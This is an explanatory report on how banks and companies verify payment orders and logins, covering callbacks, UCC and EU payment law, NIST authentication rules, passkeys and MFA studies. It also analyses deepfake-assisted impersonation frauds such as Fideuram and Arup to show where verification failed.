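Banks also use callbacks to check that a payment order came from their customer. Section 4A-201 of the Uniform Commercial Code, part of the model law on wire transfers, lists "callback procedures," codes, identifying words or numbers, and encryption as examples of what a security procedure may require. It doesn't specify how to carry out a callback or where the bank should get the phone number. Article 4A prescribes no specific procedure, according to case materials from the University at Buffalo School of Law. The bank and the customer agree on one, and a court decides whether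 it was commercially reasonable.

Amendments to the Code in 2022 changed the section. They took effect in New York on June 3, 2026, and the State Senate's website prints the versions in force before and after that date. Both list callbacks as an example of a security procedure, and under both, comparing a signature with a specimen is not by itself a security procedure. The new version adds symbols, sounds and biometrics to the examples. It also adds a rule that requiring orders to come from a known email address, IP address or phone number is not enough by itself.

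According to the official comment in a draft bill from the Maine Legislature, someone can make an order sent from elsewhere appear to come from a known address or number. Seeing the customer's number on an incoming order therefore isn't enough, though the comment adds that requiring a known address or number might count in combination with other security protocols. But calling the customer's number can be part of a security procedure.

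According to the comment, a check that a bank makes unilaterally isn't a security procedure in the legal sense, because the definition requires an agreement with the customer. A bank employee's call to a customer on a hunch is therefore excluded, even though it may well stop a fraud.

The agreement can decide who bears the loss from a false order. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Commercial Code Amendments (2022)* keeps the existing tests for whether a procedure is commercially reasonable. A court considers the customer's wishes and usual orders, the alternatives the bank offered, and the procedures that similar banks and customers use. If a customer refuses a reasonable procedure, chooses another and agrees to be bound by it, the law treats the chosen procedure as reasonable. So a company that turned down callbacks because they were slow might bear the loss from a false order that a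 call would have exposed, provided the bank acted in good faith and met its own obligations.

None of this would have helped the furniture maker, because its clerk really did order the payment, and the company would have confirmed it if the bank had called. A call from the bank can confirm that its customer wants to send the money, but only a call to the supplier can confirm whose account it is going to.

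The amendments apply only where a state has enacted them. New York did so in December 2025, joining 33 jurisdictions, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025). Tennessee's version took effect on July 1, 2026 (CryptoSlate, *Tennessee UCC controllable electronic records amendments*, 2026). Ohio's governor signed a bill in July 2026, to take effect in early October (Zofchak and Guthrie, *Ohio Enacts HB 195, Modernizing the UCC for Digital Assets*, 2026). The older uniform text also names callbacks but doesn't mention email addresses or phone numbers.

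### What companies report

AFP's figures on how widely companies use callbacks, and how well they work, are self-reported. In a January 2026 survey, 465 corporate treasury staff answered questions about the previous year, and 94% said their organization verifies transfer requests by calling an authorized contact at the payee, using a phone number from official records rather than from the email.

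In the survey, 63% rated the practice very effective, 31% effective and 6% somewhat effective. None of the other seven measures against email fraud had as many "very effective" ratings. For example, 96% of organizations trained employees to recognize fraudulent emails, but only 42% rated that training very effective.

But a company can require callbacks and still often skip them, so the 94% doesn't measure what share of requests lead to a call. The ratings are opinions, and the people giving them may not see every failure. A treasurer learns at once that a callback worked if the supplier denies the request, but may not learn that a thief answered and confirmed it until the real supplier asks for its money.

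The survey's fraud figures don't show whether callbacks work either. AFP reports that 20 of every 100 attempts succeed, but its survey covers all kinds of payments fraud, including forged checks, which a call to a payee might not prevent. Comparing companies with and without callbacks would be difficult, because 6% of 465 is only about 28 organizations, and those may differ from the rest in many other ways.

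A company could learn more by testing its own staff. Many companies already send employees simulated fraudulent emails, and 84% of the organizations in the survey retrain or reprimand those who repeatedly fail such tests or open phishing emails. In a similar test, the company could send employees a request to change a supplier's bank details, with a convincing reason not to call. It could then count how many employees called anyway, and how many of those used the number on file.

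## Out-of-band codes and multi-factor login

Websites can't call every user who logs in, so many automate the callback by sending a short code to a phone number recorded earlier and asking the user to type it into the login page. This is a form of *out-of-band verification*, confirming a request or login over a channel other than the one it came through. A thief who has only the password doesn't receive the code.

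In a callback, the clerk describes the request and the supplier can deny it. But a login code usually comes with no description of who is trying to log in, and it works for anyone who types it in before it expires.

### Two factors, one route

Suppose the furniture maker's clerk gets a text that appears to come from the company's bank and follows its link to a page that looks like the bank's. The clerk types in the password, and the impostor who runs the page passes it on to the real bank, which texts a code to the clerk's phone. The clerk types the code into the same page, and the impostor passes that on too.

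The bank has now received genuine proof of two authentication factors, something the clerk knows and something the clerk has. It also used a second channel, the phone network, to send the code. But the clerk sent both proofs back by a single route, which the impostor controls.

The code even makes the false page more convincing, because it comes from the bank's real number, in the usual format, just when the page has led the clerk to expect it. The clerk sees two channels agree, but they agree because the impostor's login attempt made the bank send the text.

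The independence problem also applies to passwords and login codes. Suppose that in a given year 2% of a company's employees give a password to an impostor, and 2% give away a login code. If these events were independent, 1 employee in 2,500 would lose both. But if nine in ten of those who type a password into a false page also enter the code, the figure is 1.8%, or about 1 in 56.

In *5 Defendants Charged Federally with Running Scheme that Targeted Victim Companies* (2024), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California describes a campaign of this kind. It alleges that a group sent mass text messages to companies' employees between September 2021 and April 2023, often warning that an account was about to be deactivated. Some employees followed the links and entered their passwords on false pages, and sometimes they also answered a two-factor request sent to their phones.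 The group allegedly used the stolen logins to take confidential company data, and stole millions of dollars in cryptocurrency from individuals.

A second factor still stops a thief who guessed the password or bought it in a leaked list, because that thief has no victim entering the code on a fake login page.

### What the US standard allows

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's current rules for logins (SP 800-63B-4). The rules apply to US government systems, but other organizations can also adopt them.

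They define an out-of-band authenticator as a physical device that the user controls and that the verifier can address individually and reach over a separate, secondary channel. Both channels may end at the same device, as when someone logs in on a phone and receives the code there, provided the device doesn't leak information between them without the user taking part. The standard permits two ways of connecting the channels:

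- The verifier sends a secret to the phone, and the user types it into the login page.
- The login page displays a secret, and the user types it into an app on the phone or scans it as a barcode. The app then sends it to the verifier.

In another method, which NIST used to accept, the verifier sent a secret over both channels, and the user approved the login on the phone if the two matched. NIST's *Change Log* lists this among the methods that the 2025 edition disallows. NIST rejected this check of consistency between channels because users in a hurry approved logins without comparing the secrets. In an *authentication fatigue* attack, an attacker sends repeated approval requests until the user accepts one to make them stop.

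Copying the code by hand shows that the user is taking part, but neither permitted method protects against a false login page. As NIST explains, manual entry doesn't tie the code to a particular login session, so an impostor can relay it. The other limits on codes do little to prevent this, because the impostor has the correct code and needs only seconds to relay it. A code must have at least six random digits, work only once and expire within 10 minutes. The verifier must disable the authenticator after at most 100 wrong attempts in a row, so someone guessing a six-digit code has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success.

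Temoshok and colleagues bar email for out-of-band login because an attacker may be able to open the mailbox with only a password, intercept the message in transit, or reroute it. A code sent by email may therefore show only that the user knows a second password, not that they possess anything.

NIST still accepts text messages and voice calls, but the public phone network is the only authenticator it classes as *restricted*. Phone-number takeover is one reason for caution. An organization that relies on the phone network must offer an unrestricted alternative, warn its users about the risks, and have a plan in case NIST stops accepting the method. The previous edition prohibited sending codes to internet-telephony numbers, but the 2025 edition dropped that rule. This is a little surprising, since some of these numbers, like mailboxes, can be accessed with only a password.

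The new edition also forbids voice comparison as a biometric check. A bank that identified callers this way wouldn't meet the standard, however accurate its software was in ordinary use. Voice cloning is an obvious reason to distrust the method. A verifier may use a face or a fingerprint, but only together with a physical device.

NIST sorts logins into three authentication assurance levels, or AALs:

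| Level | What the user must prove | Phishing resistance |
|---|---|---|
| AAL1 | At least one factor, such as a password | Not required |
| AAL2 | Two different factors | The service must offer it |
| AAL3 | Two different factors, including a cryptographic key that can't leave its hardware | Required |

A password followed by a texted code can satisfy AAL2, so the login the impostor relayed would have qualified. Federal agencies must therefore require their own staff, contractors and partners to use phishing-resistant logins.

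A verifier may also look for signs of fraud, such as an unexpected location or internet address. According to Temoshok and colleagues, these signs do not raise a login's level or substitute for a factor. A login from the usual city, hour and kind of computer is consistent with the account's owner, but those details do not prove that the person possesses anything.

### How a passkey works

*Phishing resistance* means an impostor site can't get a proof that works at the real site, even if the user is fooled. NIST defines it as a property of the login protocol that holds "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant" (the person logging in).

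A *passkey* achieves this by giving the user nothing to type into the page. It relies on public-key cryptography, in which a *private key* can sign a message, while a matching *public key* can check the signature but can't produce one. Logging in to a bank at the invented address bank.example works like this:

1. When the clerk sets up the passkey, the clerk's phone or computer creates a pair of keys for bank.example. It keeps the private key, stored under that name, and gives the bank the public key.
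2. At each login, the bank sends a *challenge*, a fresh random number of at least 64 bits. Because the number is new each time, a recording of an old login is useless.
3. The clerk's browser passes on the challenge along with the name of the site it is actually connected to. The clerk unlocks the private key with a fingerprint or a PIN.
4. The device looks up the key stored under that name and signs a message that covers both the challenge and the name.
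5. The bank checks the signature with the public key, and checks that the message contains its own name and the challenge it has just sent.

Suppose the clerk is on the impostor's page, bank-login.example. The impostor can start a login at the real bank, receive a real challenge and pass it to the clerk's browser. But the browser reports the name bank-login.example to the device, which has no key for that name. Even if the device did produce a signature, the signature would cover the wrong name and the bank would reject it.

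With a typed code, the login is safe only if the clerk notices an inconsistency, such as an extra word in the web address. With a passkey, the browser compares the names, so the signature doesn't depend on whether the clerk is convinced by the page, the text that led to it or a helpful caller who claims to be from the bank.

Passkeys also show that the number of channels is a poor measure of a login's strength. Someone who logs in to a bank with a passkey on a laptop may use only one channel, from the browser to the bank. The device is the possession factor, and the PIN or fingerprint is a second factor. This login still resists an impostor who would get past a password and a code sent over two channels.

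NIST calls the method *verifier name binding* because it ties the proof to the name of the site. It depends on the certificates browsers use to check who owns a name, so an impostor who obtained a false certificate for bank.example could get around it. A stricter method, *channel binding*, ties the signature to a single encrypted connection, so a signature made for one connection fails on any other. US government smart cards work this way.

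Neither method protects everything around the login. Once the user has logged in, the site normally gives the browser a *session cookie*, a secret that stands in for the login until the session ends. Malicious software that copies the cookie may be able to take over the session without the passkey. Temoshok and colleagues mention an emerging remedy, which makes the browser prove that it holds a secret instead of presenting it. Cloud services also copy many passkeys to a user's other devices. This is convenient, but it gives attackers another way in through the cloud account, and NIST doesn't allow such passkeys at AAL3.

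A site may also keep the password and texted code for users who don't have their passkey with them. The impostor can then ask for those on a fake page, and the user's judgement is again the only protection.

### Approving one payment and no other

A passkey can establish who logged in, but a program hidden on a clerk's computer could still change the account number in a payment after the login. *Transaction binding* addresses this data integrity problem by making an approval valid only for the exact action shown to the approver.

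EU law has required this for online payments under the name *dynamic linking*. It is part of *strong customer authentication*, the EU's term for checking at least two factors when someone pays or accesses a payment account online. Under Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2018/389, the payer must be made aware of the amount and the payee, and the approval code must be specific to both. The bank may accept the code only for that amount and payee, and any change to either must invalidate it.

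Suppose the clerk orders a payment of €48,000 to the supplier's old account, which ends in 4471. The bank could work out the code from the amount a, the payee p and a one-time number r, using a secret key k:

code = F(k, a, p, r)

The bank calculates the code from the payment details, including the payee, using a function whose output nobody can predict without the key. It sends the clerk's phone a message showing €48,000, the account ending in 4471 and the code. If a program on the computer then changes the payee to an account ending in 9035, the bank recalculates the code and gets a different result, except for the roughly one time in a million when two six-digit codes match by chance.

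This is only one way to do it. The Official Journal of the European Union (2018) names one-time passwords and digital signatures as possible bases for the code, and leaves the choice of technology open. The European Banking Authority (EBA) has confirmed that the choice is open and that the payer's own device doesn't have to compute the code.

If the program changes the account number *before* the order reaches the bank, the code will be valid for the thief's account. The clerk can still catch this because the phone message will show an account ending in 9035 while the computer shows 4471. Comparing the two channels is useful here because the bank chose the second channel and sent its own version of the order to a device on file, so a program that controls only the computer can't make the two account numbers match. If the clerk does everything in an app on one phone, a program that controls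 the phone might falsify both displays. The regulation therefore also requires banks to protect the information shown to the payer.

Companies often pay many suppliers in one batch, and the code for a batch has to be specific to the total and to the payees listed. If a batch pays one supplier €48,000 and another €3,000, swapping the two amounts changes neither the total nor the list of payees. A bank could easily bind each amount to its payee, but the wording doesn't clearly require it.

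Transaction binding, like a confirmation call from the bank, wouldn't have protected the clerk in the original story. The clerk would have seen the new account number in the bank's message and approved it.

### What the new EU rules change

The EU is replacing its payment law with a Payment Services Regulation, which isn't yet in force. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on October 29, 2026 by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A European Parliament committee approved the rules on December 1, and a final vote is due on December 14 (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). According to a timetable from Finologee, a financial software company, most of the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, which would be late 2028 at the earliest.

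The compromise text from the Council of the EU keeps dynamic linking for remote payments. It extends the requirement to contactless payments on a phone if the phone needs the internet to authenticate them, although banks may use other measures with the same effect. The EBA is to draft new technical standards within a year of the regulation entering into force, so the details of Article 5 may change.

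The text also requires strong authentication when a customer changes a password or contact information online, which helps protect the phone number that receives later codes.

The two factors must normally be of different kinds, but the new rules will let a bank use two bodily traits, such as a face and a fingerprint, if it can show its regulator that they are fully independent. The EBA has to write guidelines on how to assess this independence. Independence may be hard to show when one phone makes both comparisons, because a thief who controlled the phone might be able to fake both.

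The change most relevant to the clerk's problem is a wider duty on banks to check that the payee's name matches the account number before sending money. Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* explains that this will cover transfers outside the existing EU rules on instant payments, and that a bank may have to compensate customers if it fails to check. If the clerk had entered the supplier's name with the thief's account number, the bank should have reported a mismatch. The check would be weaker against a thief who opened an account in a very similar name, or who persuaded the clerk that the supplier now collected payments through another company.

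The regulation also gives consumers a conditional right to a refund when a fraudster has posed as their bank. A furniture maker deceived by a fake supplier would have no claim under that rule, because it is not a consumer and the fraudster did not pose as its bank.

### How many attacks a second factor stops

Doerfler, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, examined more than 350,000 attempts to hijack Google accounts. When a login looked suspicious, Google asked for an extra proof, and the study measured how often each kind stopped the attacker. Google's own summary gives these rates:

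| Extra proof | Automated attacks stopped | Bulk phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code sent by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |

Google found no successful phishing of users who relied only on security keys, small devices that sign a login much as a passkey does. Questions about the user were far less effective, and some, such as where the user had last logged in, stopped as few as 10% of phishing attempts.

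A texted code failed to stop 4% of attackers who phished in bulk and 24% of those who targeted a particular victim. These rates are for attackers in 2019. A texted code stops phishers who collect only passwords, but it would stop a smaller share of phishers if more of them learned to relay codes. The prompts are also outdated, since Temoshok and colleagues no longer accept one that the user only has to approve.

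In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Romero and colleagues (2023) studied Microsoft business accounts that had shown suspicious activity. They estimated that multi-factor login reduces the risk of compromise by 99.22% overall, and by 98.56% where the password has leaked. Dedicated authentication apps protected accounts better than text messages did.

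The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, and a high average can hide a serious weakness. If 99 of every 100 attacks use a guessed or leaked password, a second factor that stopped all of those but no relayed logins would still block 99% of attacks. For a company that expects to be targeted, Google's 76% is more relevant than Microsoft's 99%.

### When the user is locked out

Google also reported an experiment in which 38% of users didn't have access to their phone when asked for it. Every login system needs a way to let such people back in, and a thief who can't defeat the login can try to exploit that recovery method instead.

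In a lawsuit filed in California in July 2025, the cleaning-products company Clorox alleges that in August 2023 someone phoned the help desk that the contractor Cognizant ran for it, posed as an employee and asked for a password. Cognizant's staff allegedly provided the password and reset the employee's multi-factor login without verifying who was calling. Clorox put the damage at $380 million. Cognizant denies fault, saying that it provided only a narrow help-desk service and didn't manage Clorox's cybersecurity.

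The British retailer Marks & Spencer stopped taking online orders for more than six weeks after an intrusion in April 2025. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that the intruders had got in through a sophisticated impersonation involving a third party. He said they had posed as a particular person and had that person's details, rather than simply asking for a new password.

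By Clorox's account, a single question might have stopped the caller. But an impostor who has prepared for the call can supply an employee number and a date of birth, and this kind of proof did worst in Google's study.

Temoshok and colleagues set stricter rules for *account recovery*, which is what a user needs after losing the means to log in at the required level. To recover an account at AAL2, the user must do one of the following:

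- Provide two recovery codes obtained by different methods. A code may be one that the user saved earlier, one that the service sends to an address on file, or one that it sends to a trusted associate whom the user named in advance.
- Provide one such code and also log in with a single factor that still works.
- Repeat the original proof of identity, if the service required one when it opened the account.

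An account at AAL3 usually follows the same rules. But if the owner first proved their identity in person at the highest level, the service must compare a biometric trait with the one it recorded then.

These rules would stop a caller who had only a good story. But they still allow a user to replace a phishing-resistant key with two codes typed by hand, and a user who can be talked into typing one code into a fake page can probably be talked into typing two. The service may also email a recovery code that is valid for up to 24 hours, although email is too weak for an ordinary login under the same standard.

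The standard also lets an organization use its own recovery method, such as interaction with a help desk agent, if it bases the method on a documented risk analysis. That analysis should consider repeated calls. If each agent independently turns away an impostor 95% of the time, an impostor who calls 14 times has a 51% chance of being accepted at least once. A login page counts wrong codes and disables the authenticator after too many, so a help desk should likewise count failed calls about the same employee.

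The service must also notify the user of any recovery and include instructions for anyone who didn't request it. It must support at least two notification addresses per account and, in most cases, send the notice to every address on file except postal ones. This helps only if the real employee reads the notice before the thief has finished, so delaying when the new login starts to work would make the notice more useful.

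A help desk could also call the employee back on a number on file, but an impostor will say they have lost that phone. Calling the employee's manager avoids this problem, though an honest employee then stays locked out until the manager answers.

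## One adversary in every channel

The clerk at the furniture maker had only an email and a phone call to rely on. In three much larger frauds, the victims also received signed documents, joined video calls or heard the voice of someone they knew, and all of it was consistent. The third case is still an allegation that no court has tried.

### Fideuram, February 2026

Fideuram is the private banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's largest bank. In February 2026 it sent about €95 million to foreign accounts on the instructions of Paolo Molesini, its chairman at the time. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) retells the reconstruction by Corriere della Sera, the newspaper that broke the story. The contacts came in this order:

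| Contact | Who started it | What it seemed to show |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp message to Molesini in the name of Intesa's chief executive | The fraudsters | The parent company urgently needed transfers for a deal abroad |
| Phone call to Molesini in the voice of a lawyer he knew personally | The fraudsters | A large international law firm was handling the deal |
| Emails to Molesini, apparently from the law firm | The fraudsters | Which companies and accounts to pay |
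| Request to Fideuram's finance director | Molesini, who believed the story | The chairman wanted the transfers made |

The fake chief executive said that technical problems kept Intesa from making the transfers itself. The amount was also plausible for a bank that manages about €450 billion. The real lawyer knew nothing about the deal, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026), and Molesini is not under investigation.

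*Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026), an article on a little-known website, gives more details and describes a seizure decree from the Court of Milan. According to this account, the WhatsApp message came from a different number from the one Molesini had for the chief executive, but the familiar tone convinced him. The false lawyer had him sign a confidentiality agreement, then sent him a power of attorney that Intesa's top managers had apparently signed, along with eleven payment instructions on the law firm's letterhead.

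Williams also reports that the fraudsters separately sent the head of finance a WhatsApp message in the name of Fideuram's own chief executive. They wrote that Molesini would ask him for urgent and confidential transfers. When the real Molesini did, the message seemed to be true.

The first transfer left on February 23, the same day as the first message to Molesini. Williams says that two days later Banco BPI, the Portuguese bank that had received it, warned Fideuram that the transactions looked suspicious. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) cites two unnamed sources who say that Fideuram quickly detected the irregularities, and il Giornale credits the bank's internal controls. These accounts may be compatible, since Williams says Fideuram's own checks began after the Portuguese warning.

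The reports also disagree about the money. Reuters' sources say that Fideuram sent €95 million, that about €53 million came back and that €36 million is missing, which leaves about €6 million unexplained. Williams gives a total of €95.18 million, of which €42.565 million came back from a Hong Kong account and Banco BPI blocked €13.1 million. That leaves €39.5 million. La Stampa's *Banche, truffa con l'Ai* gives the same figure and the same dates.

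This agreement makes Williams more credible on the sums and the timing. It doesn't confirm the unfamiliar number, the message to the head of finance or the warning from Portugal. Those still need a better source, ideally the decree itself.

La Stampa reports that Banca Ifis and a cooperative bank were victims along with Fideuram, and il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l’IA truffate tre banche* (2026) puts the damage to three banks at €35 million, €24 million and €2 million.

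### Arup, January 2024

An employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email in the name of the company's chief financial officer in Britain, asking for help with a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing, but then received an invitation to a video meeting and there saw and heard what appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues. The employee then made 15 transfers, totalling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million), to five local bank accounts. Hong Kong police described the case to reporters in February 2024, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim.

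According to the police, everyone else in the meeting was fake. The employee discovered the fraud about a week after the first contact, when he or she asked head office about the transaction.

The employee correctly suspected that the email was phishing, but then took the familiar faces in the meeting as confirmation of the request. The fraudsters had both sent the email and set up the meeting. Joining a meeting through a link in an invitation is much like calling the phone number in a suspicious email.

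Whoever runs a video meeting can also fill every window on the screen, so seeing a fifth colleague agree adds almost no evidence beyond seeing the first.

Police said the fraudsters had created the meeting video in advance from public footage. The figures on the screen asked the employee for a self-introduction and gave instructions, and then the meeting ended abruptly. An unexpected question might have exposed the recording, but it would be a much weaker test today because software can now replace a face and voice during a live conversation.

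### The New York indictment

On November 5, 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three men. The prosecutors allege that the men and their accomplices impersonated chief executives and lawyers and took about $129 million from companies around the world. The US Department of Justice says in *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) that police arrested the men in Spain and the United Kingdom and that extradition requests are pending. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current name for AI.) Heaton (2026) reports in *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* that lawyers for one of the men deny the charges.

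The usual target was someone in accounting, and ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) describes the alleged sequence:

1. The employee received an email, apparently from the chief executive, asking for help with a confidential transaction.
2. The group arranged a phone or video call and used AI to mimic the chief executive's voice, and sometimes the face.
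3. The false chief executive told the employee to contact a lawyer at a major law firm.
4. Another member of the group played the lawyer and told the employee where to wire the money.

The group started the first two contacts, but in the third step the employee was supposed to contact the lawyer. The lawyer's contact details came from the same people as the request, so this wasn't a callback, though it could feel like checking the story with an outside expert.

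The group generally used the names of real lawyers at real firms, according to Brinsa's *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money*, a blog post that quotes the indictment. A quick search would have confirmed that the lawyer existed, but not that the caller was that lawyer.

Heaton argues that the second voice was there to stop anyone checking. A handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call", which prosecutors say one defendant kept, supports this. Brinsa quotes a line for employees who wondered whether a colleague had also signed a nondisclosure agreement: "XYZ said you'd probably ask if anyone else had been NDA'd". XYZ stands for the chief executive, and the scripted answer was "not yet". An employee who heard this would find it awkward to check with a colleague.

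ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) lists six victims and their alleged losses, from $2.7 million at a Rhode Island bank to $11.6 million at a British financial technology company. Those losses add up to about $32 million, a quarter of the total. The published accounts don't explain how these companies found out.

One reported attempt failed. In October 2024, an employee of a major New York investment bank received an email about a deal, sent through an electronic signature service, with a nondisclosure agreement attached and the name of a lawyer to call. The employee authorized a wire of about $2.85 million, but the bank's back office stopped it. According to Brinsa, the indictment doesn't include the reason.

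### The powers the fraudsters needed

In all three frauds, the fraudsters had to send convincing false messages and receive the replies. They didn't need to intercept those replies, because they had supplied the phone numbers, addresses and meeting links themselves. Il Giornale reports that nobody had to break into a computer system to deceive Fideuram, and Arup has said that the fraud didn't compromise its internal systems. None of the accounts describes a phone-number takeover or a change to the victim's contact records.

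None of them describes a callback to a contact on file before the money left, either. Nobody seems to have tried one, so these frauds didn't defeat the callback. If Williams is right about the unfamiliar number, Molesini knew the chief executive's usual number, and calling it would probably have ended the fraud on the first day. The Arup employee exposed the fraud by contacting head office through a route that the fraudsters hadn't supplied, but only after the transfers.

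Secrecy explains only part of this. A confidential deal gives an employee a reason not to ask colleagues, but calling the chief executive about the chief executive's own request reveals nothing to anyone new. The fraudsters had to make that call feel unnecessary. A lawyer who already knew all about the deal could do that, as could a deadline or a reluctance to bother a very senior person twice about the same matter.

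These cases don't show how often callbacks work. Prosecutors say the New York defendants targeted thousands of companies, so most attempts must have failed, but nobody has reported how many failed because an employee called to check. Some criminals can also defeat a callback, such as the one in Elliott's example who had replaced the customer's phone number in the bank's records. But a criminal who can steal tens of millions without that ability has little reason to acquire it.

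The number of people involved made no difference to the victims. The false chief executive and the false lawyer in the New York case may well have been two different men, with different voices and phone lines, but they were a single adversary because they shared a script and a goal.

### Why a second approver can fail

Many companies require two people to approve a large payment. This adds little protection if the second approver simply trusts the first.

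Fideuram's finance director paid on the chairman's instructions, according to il Giornale. He wasn't an independent source, because he knew about the deal from Molesini, who knew about it from the fraudsters. Likewise, the furniture maker's colleague in purchasing knew about the new bank only from the same email.

The message that Williams describes would have made this worse. As far as the finance director could tell, two people had told him about the transfers, the bank's chief executive in writing and its chairman in a direct request. The chairman was real and sincere. The fraudsters had controlled only the written channel, but they had caused the chairman's request, so they could predict it.

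Identifying the chairman more carefully would not have helped. The finance director could have called Molesini on a number he had used for years, or walked into his office, and Molesini would have confirmed the request. He really had made it, and he presumably had the authority to. The mistake came earlier, when Molesini accepted the WhatsApp message. A callback therefore has to go to the person who supposedly originated the request, in this case the chief executive of Intesa, and not to the last honest person who passed it on. Calling Fideuram's own chief executive would also have worked, since he would have denied sending the message.

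A second approver is most useful when the fraudsters haven't reached that person and he or she relies on different information from the first. Banco BPI met both conditions, if its warning happened as Williams says. It had heard no story about a secret acquisition. Unlike Fideuram, it could see the accounts that received the money, and perhaps that large sums were arriving for companies that had never handled such amounts.

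The back office in New York may have had the same advantage, but it could also have stopped the wire over a missing form. The Rhode Island bank allegedly lost its $2.7 million to the same method a month later, and nobody has published a comparison of the two banks' procedures. Brinsa suggests that someone who wasn't on the call should confirm the receiving account, using information the callers didn't supply. He adds that the company should stand by an employee who holds a wire, even if the caller turns out to be the real boss.

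That last condition is easy to neglect. The chairman's urgent deals are nearly always real, and a finance director risks his standing each time he delays a real one. He will soon learn to approve them immediately unless the payment system makes the delay automatic.

### Recognizing a cloned voice

Molesini knew the lawyer personally and thought he recognized him. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, *Scientific Reports*, 2025) tested how reliable such impressions are. Participants judged whether pairs of recordings came from the same person. When one recording was real and the other was an AI clone of the same speaker, they said it was the same person about 80% of the time. In a separate task, they identified an AI voice as AI only about 60% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

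The first result limits how much a recognized voice can prove. If listeners always recognized the real speaker and accepted a clone 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio of a familiar voice would be 1/0.8, or 1.25. Listeners sometimes fail to recognize a real speaker, so the true ratio is lower. This limit applies when the adversary has a clone, but a familiar voice is still good evidence that the speaker is not a thief using his own voice.

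The participants didn't know the speakers, and people may be better at detecting a fake of a close colleague's voice. But the participants were listening for fakes in a quiet task, while an employee who takes an urgent call over a phone line expects to hear the boss.

A newer study, *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025), tested whether cloned voices sound human. Listeners judged 58% of cloned voices to be human, and 62% of real ones. That gives a likelihood ratio of 62/58, or about 1.07, so the fact that a voice sounds human is almost no evidence that it is real rather than cloned. AI voices that didn't copy a particular person passed for human only 41% of the time.

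For video, *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 56 papers. People classified videos correctly about 57% of the time, and the margin of error included 50%, the rate expected from guessing. The experiments mostly used short clips, so they don't show how well people would spot a deepfake of a colleague in a half-hour meeting. All of these studies tested software that is now at least a year old, and cloning has probably improved since.

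*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) collected deepfakes that circulated on social media in 2024 and tested publicly available detectors on them. The detectors did much worse on these than on the older test sets researchers had used to evaluate them. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as trained forensic analysts. A company could use such software to flag suspicious calls, but it shouldn't take a pass as confirmation of the caller's identity.

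### How much of it was AI

Reporters often write that fraudsters used a deepfake without explaining how anyone knows. A company that has lost millions may prefer to blame remarkable technology than a skipped phone call. Firms that sell detection software also benefit from the story. Reporters can seldom check it, because few people record their phone calls.

The evidence of AI use is thin in all three cases. The claim that AI produced the lawyer's voice at Fideuram rests on Corriere della Sera's reconstruction and Reuters' unnamed sources, and none of the coverage cites a recording or a forensic analysis. A good human mimic could also have fooled Molesini, especially if he expected the lawyer to call. The evidence at Arup is stronger because both the police and the company said that the fraudsters used fake voices and images, but no recording of the meeting has been made public. In the New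 York case, prosecutors will have to support their claim in court if the men stand trial. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) points out that the prosecutors' press release doesn't name the tools.

Some of the roles hardly needed AI. An accountant who has never spoken to a London lawyer can't tell whether the voice is wrong, so a man with a suitable accent and a script will do. Voice cloning is useful mainly for impersonating people the victim knows.

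The plot is also older than convincing voice clones. Il Giornale mentions an earlier fraud in which the Italian engineering group Maire Tecnimont lost €18 million. The Economic Times, an Indian newspaper, reported in January 2019 that the head of the group's Indian subsidiary had received emails in the name of the group's chief executive about a secret acquisition in China. In the conference calls that followed, different people played the chief executive, a Swiss lawyer and other senior managers, and the victim sent the money to Hong Kong. The report doesn't mention AI, and the callers were apparently just people talking on the phone.

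A company can learn from these frauds without knowing whether a voice was synthetic, because a callback to the real chief executive would have exposed a mimic and a clone equally well. That uncertainty matters more for predicting how common such frauds will become. Few groups can attempt one if it takes several confident actors with the right accents, but if software can supply the voices, one person can play every role, and a growing share of fraudsters will be able to make every incoming channel agree.

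## What can be verified when every channel can be forged

A callback protects the clerk at the furniture maker only if the thief can't answer the supplier's phone. Suppose the thief can answer it, and can also read, change or block every email, text and call between the two companies. Whether the clerk can still verify a request depends on what the clerk and the real supplier have that the thief lacks.

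### An adversary who runs the network

Researchers usually describe this adversary with the *Dolev-Yao model*. In *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, Dolev and Yao (1983) imagined a "saboteur" who can obtain any message on a network, block it, replace it, and start conversations in someone else's name. According to O'Reilly's textbook extract *The Dolev-Yao model*, nearly all later work on security protocols has used the same adversary.

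Dolev and Yao's first example shows that the saboteur can learn a secret without breaking the encryption. Alice encrypts a secret so that only Bob can read it, and adds her name to the message unencrypted. Bob confirms receipt by encrypting the same secret for whoever is named as the sender and returning it. The saboteur intercepts Alice's message, replaces her name with his own and sends it on. Bob then decrypts the secret, encrypts it for the saboteur and sends it to him.

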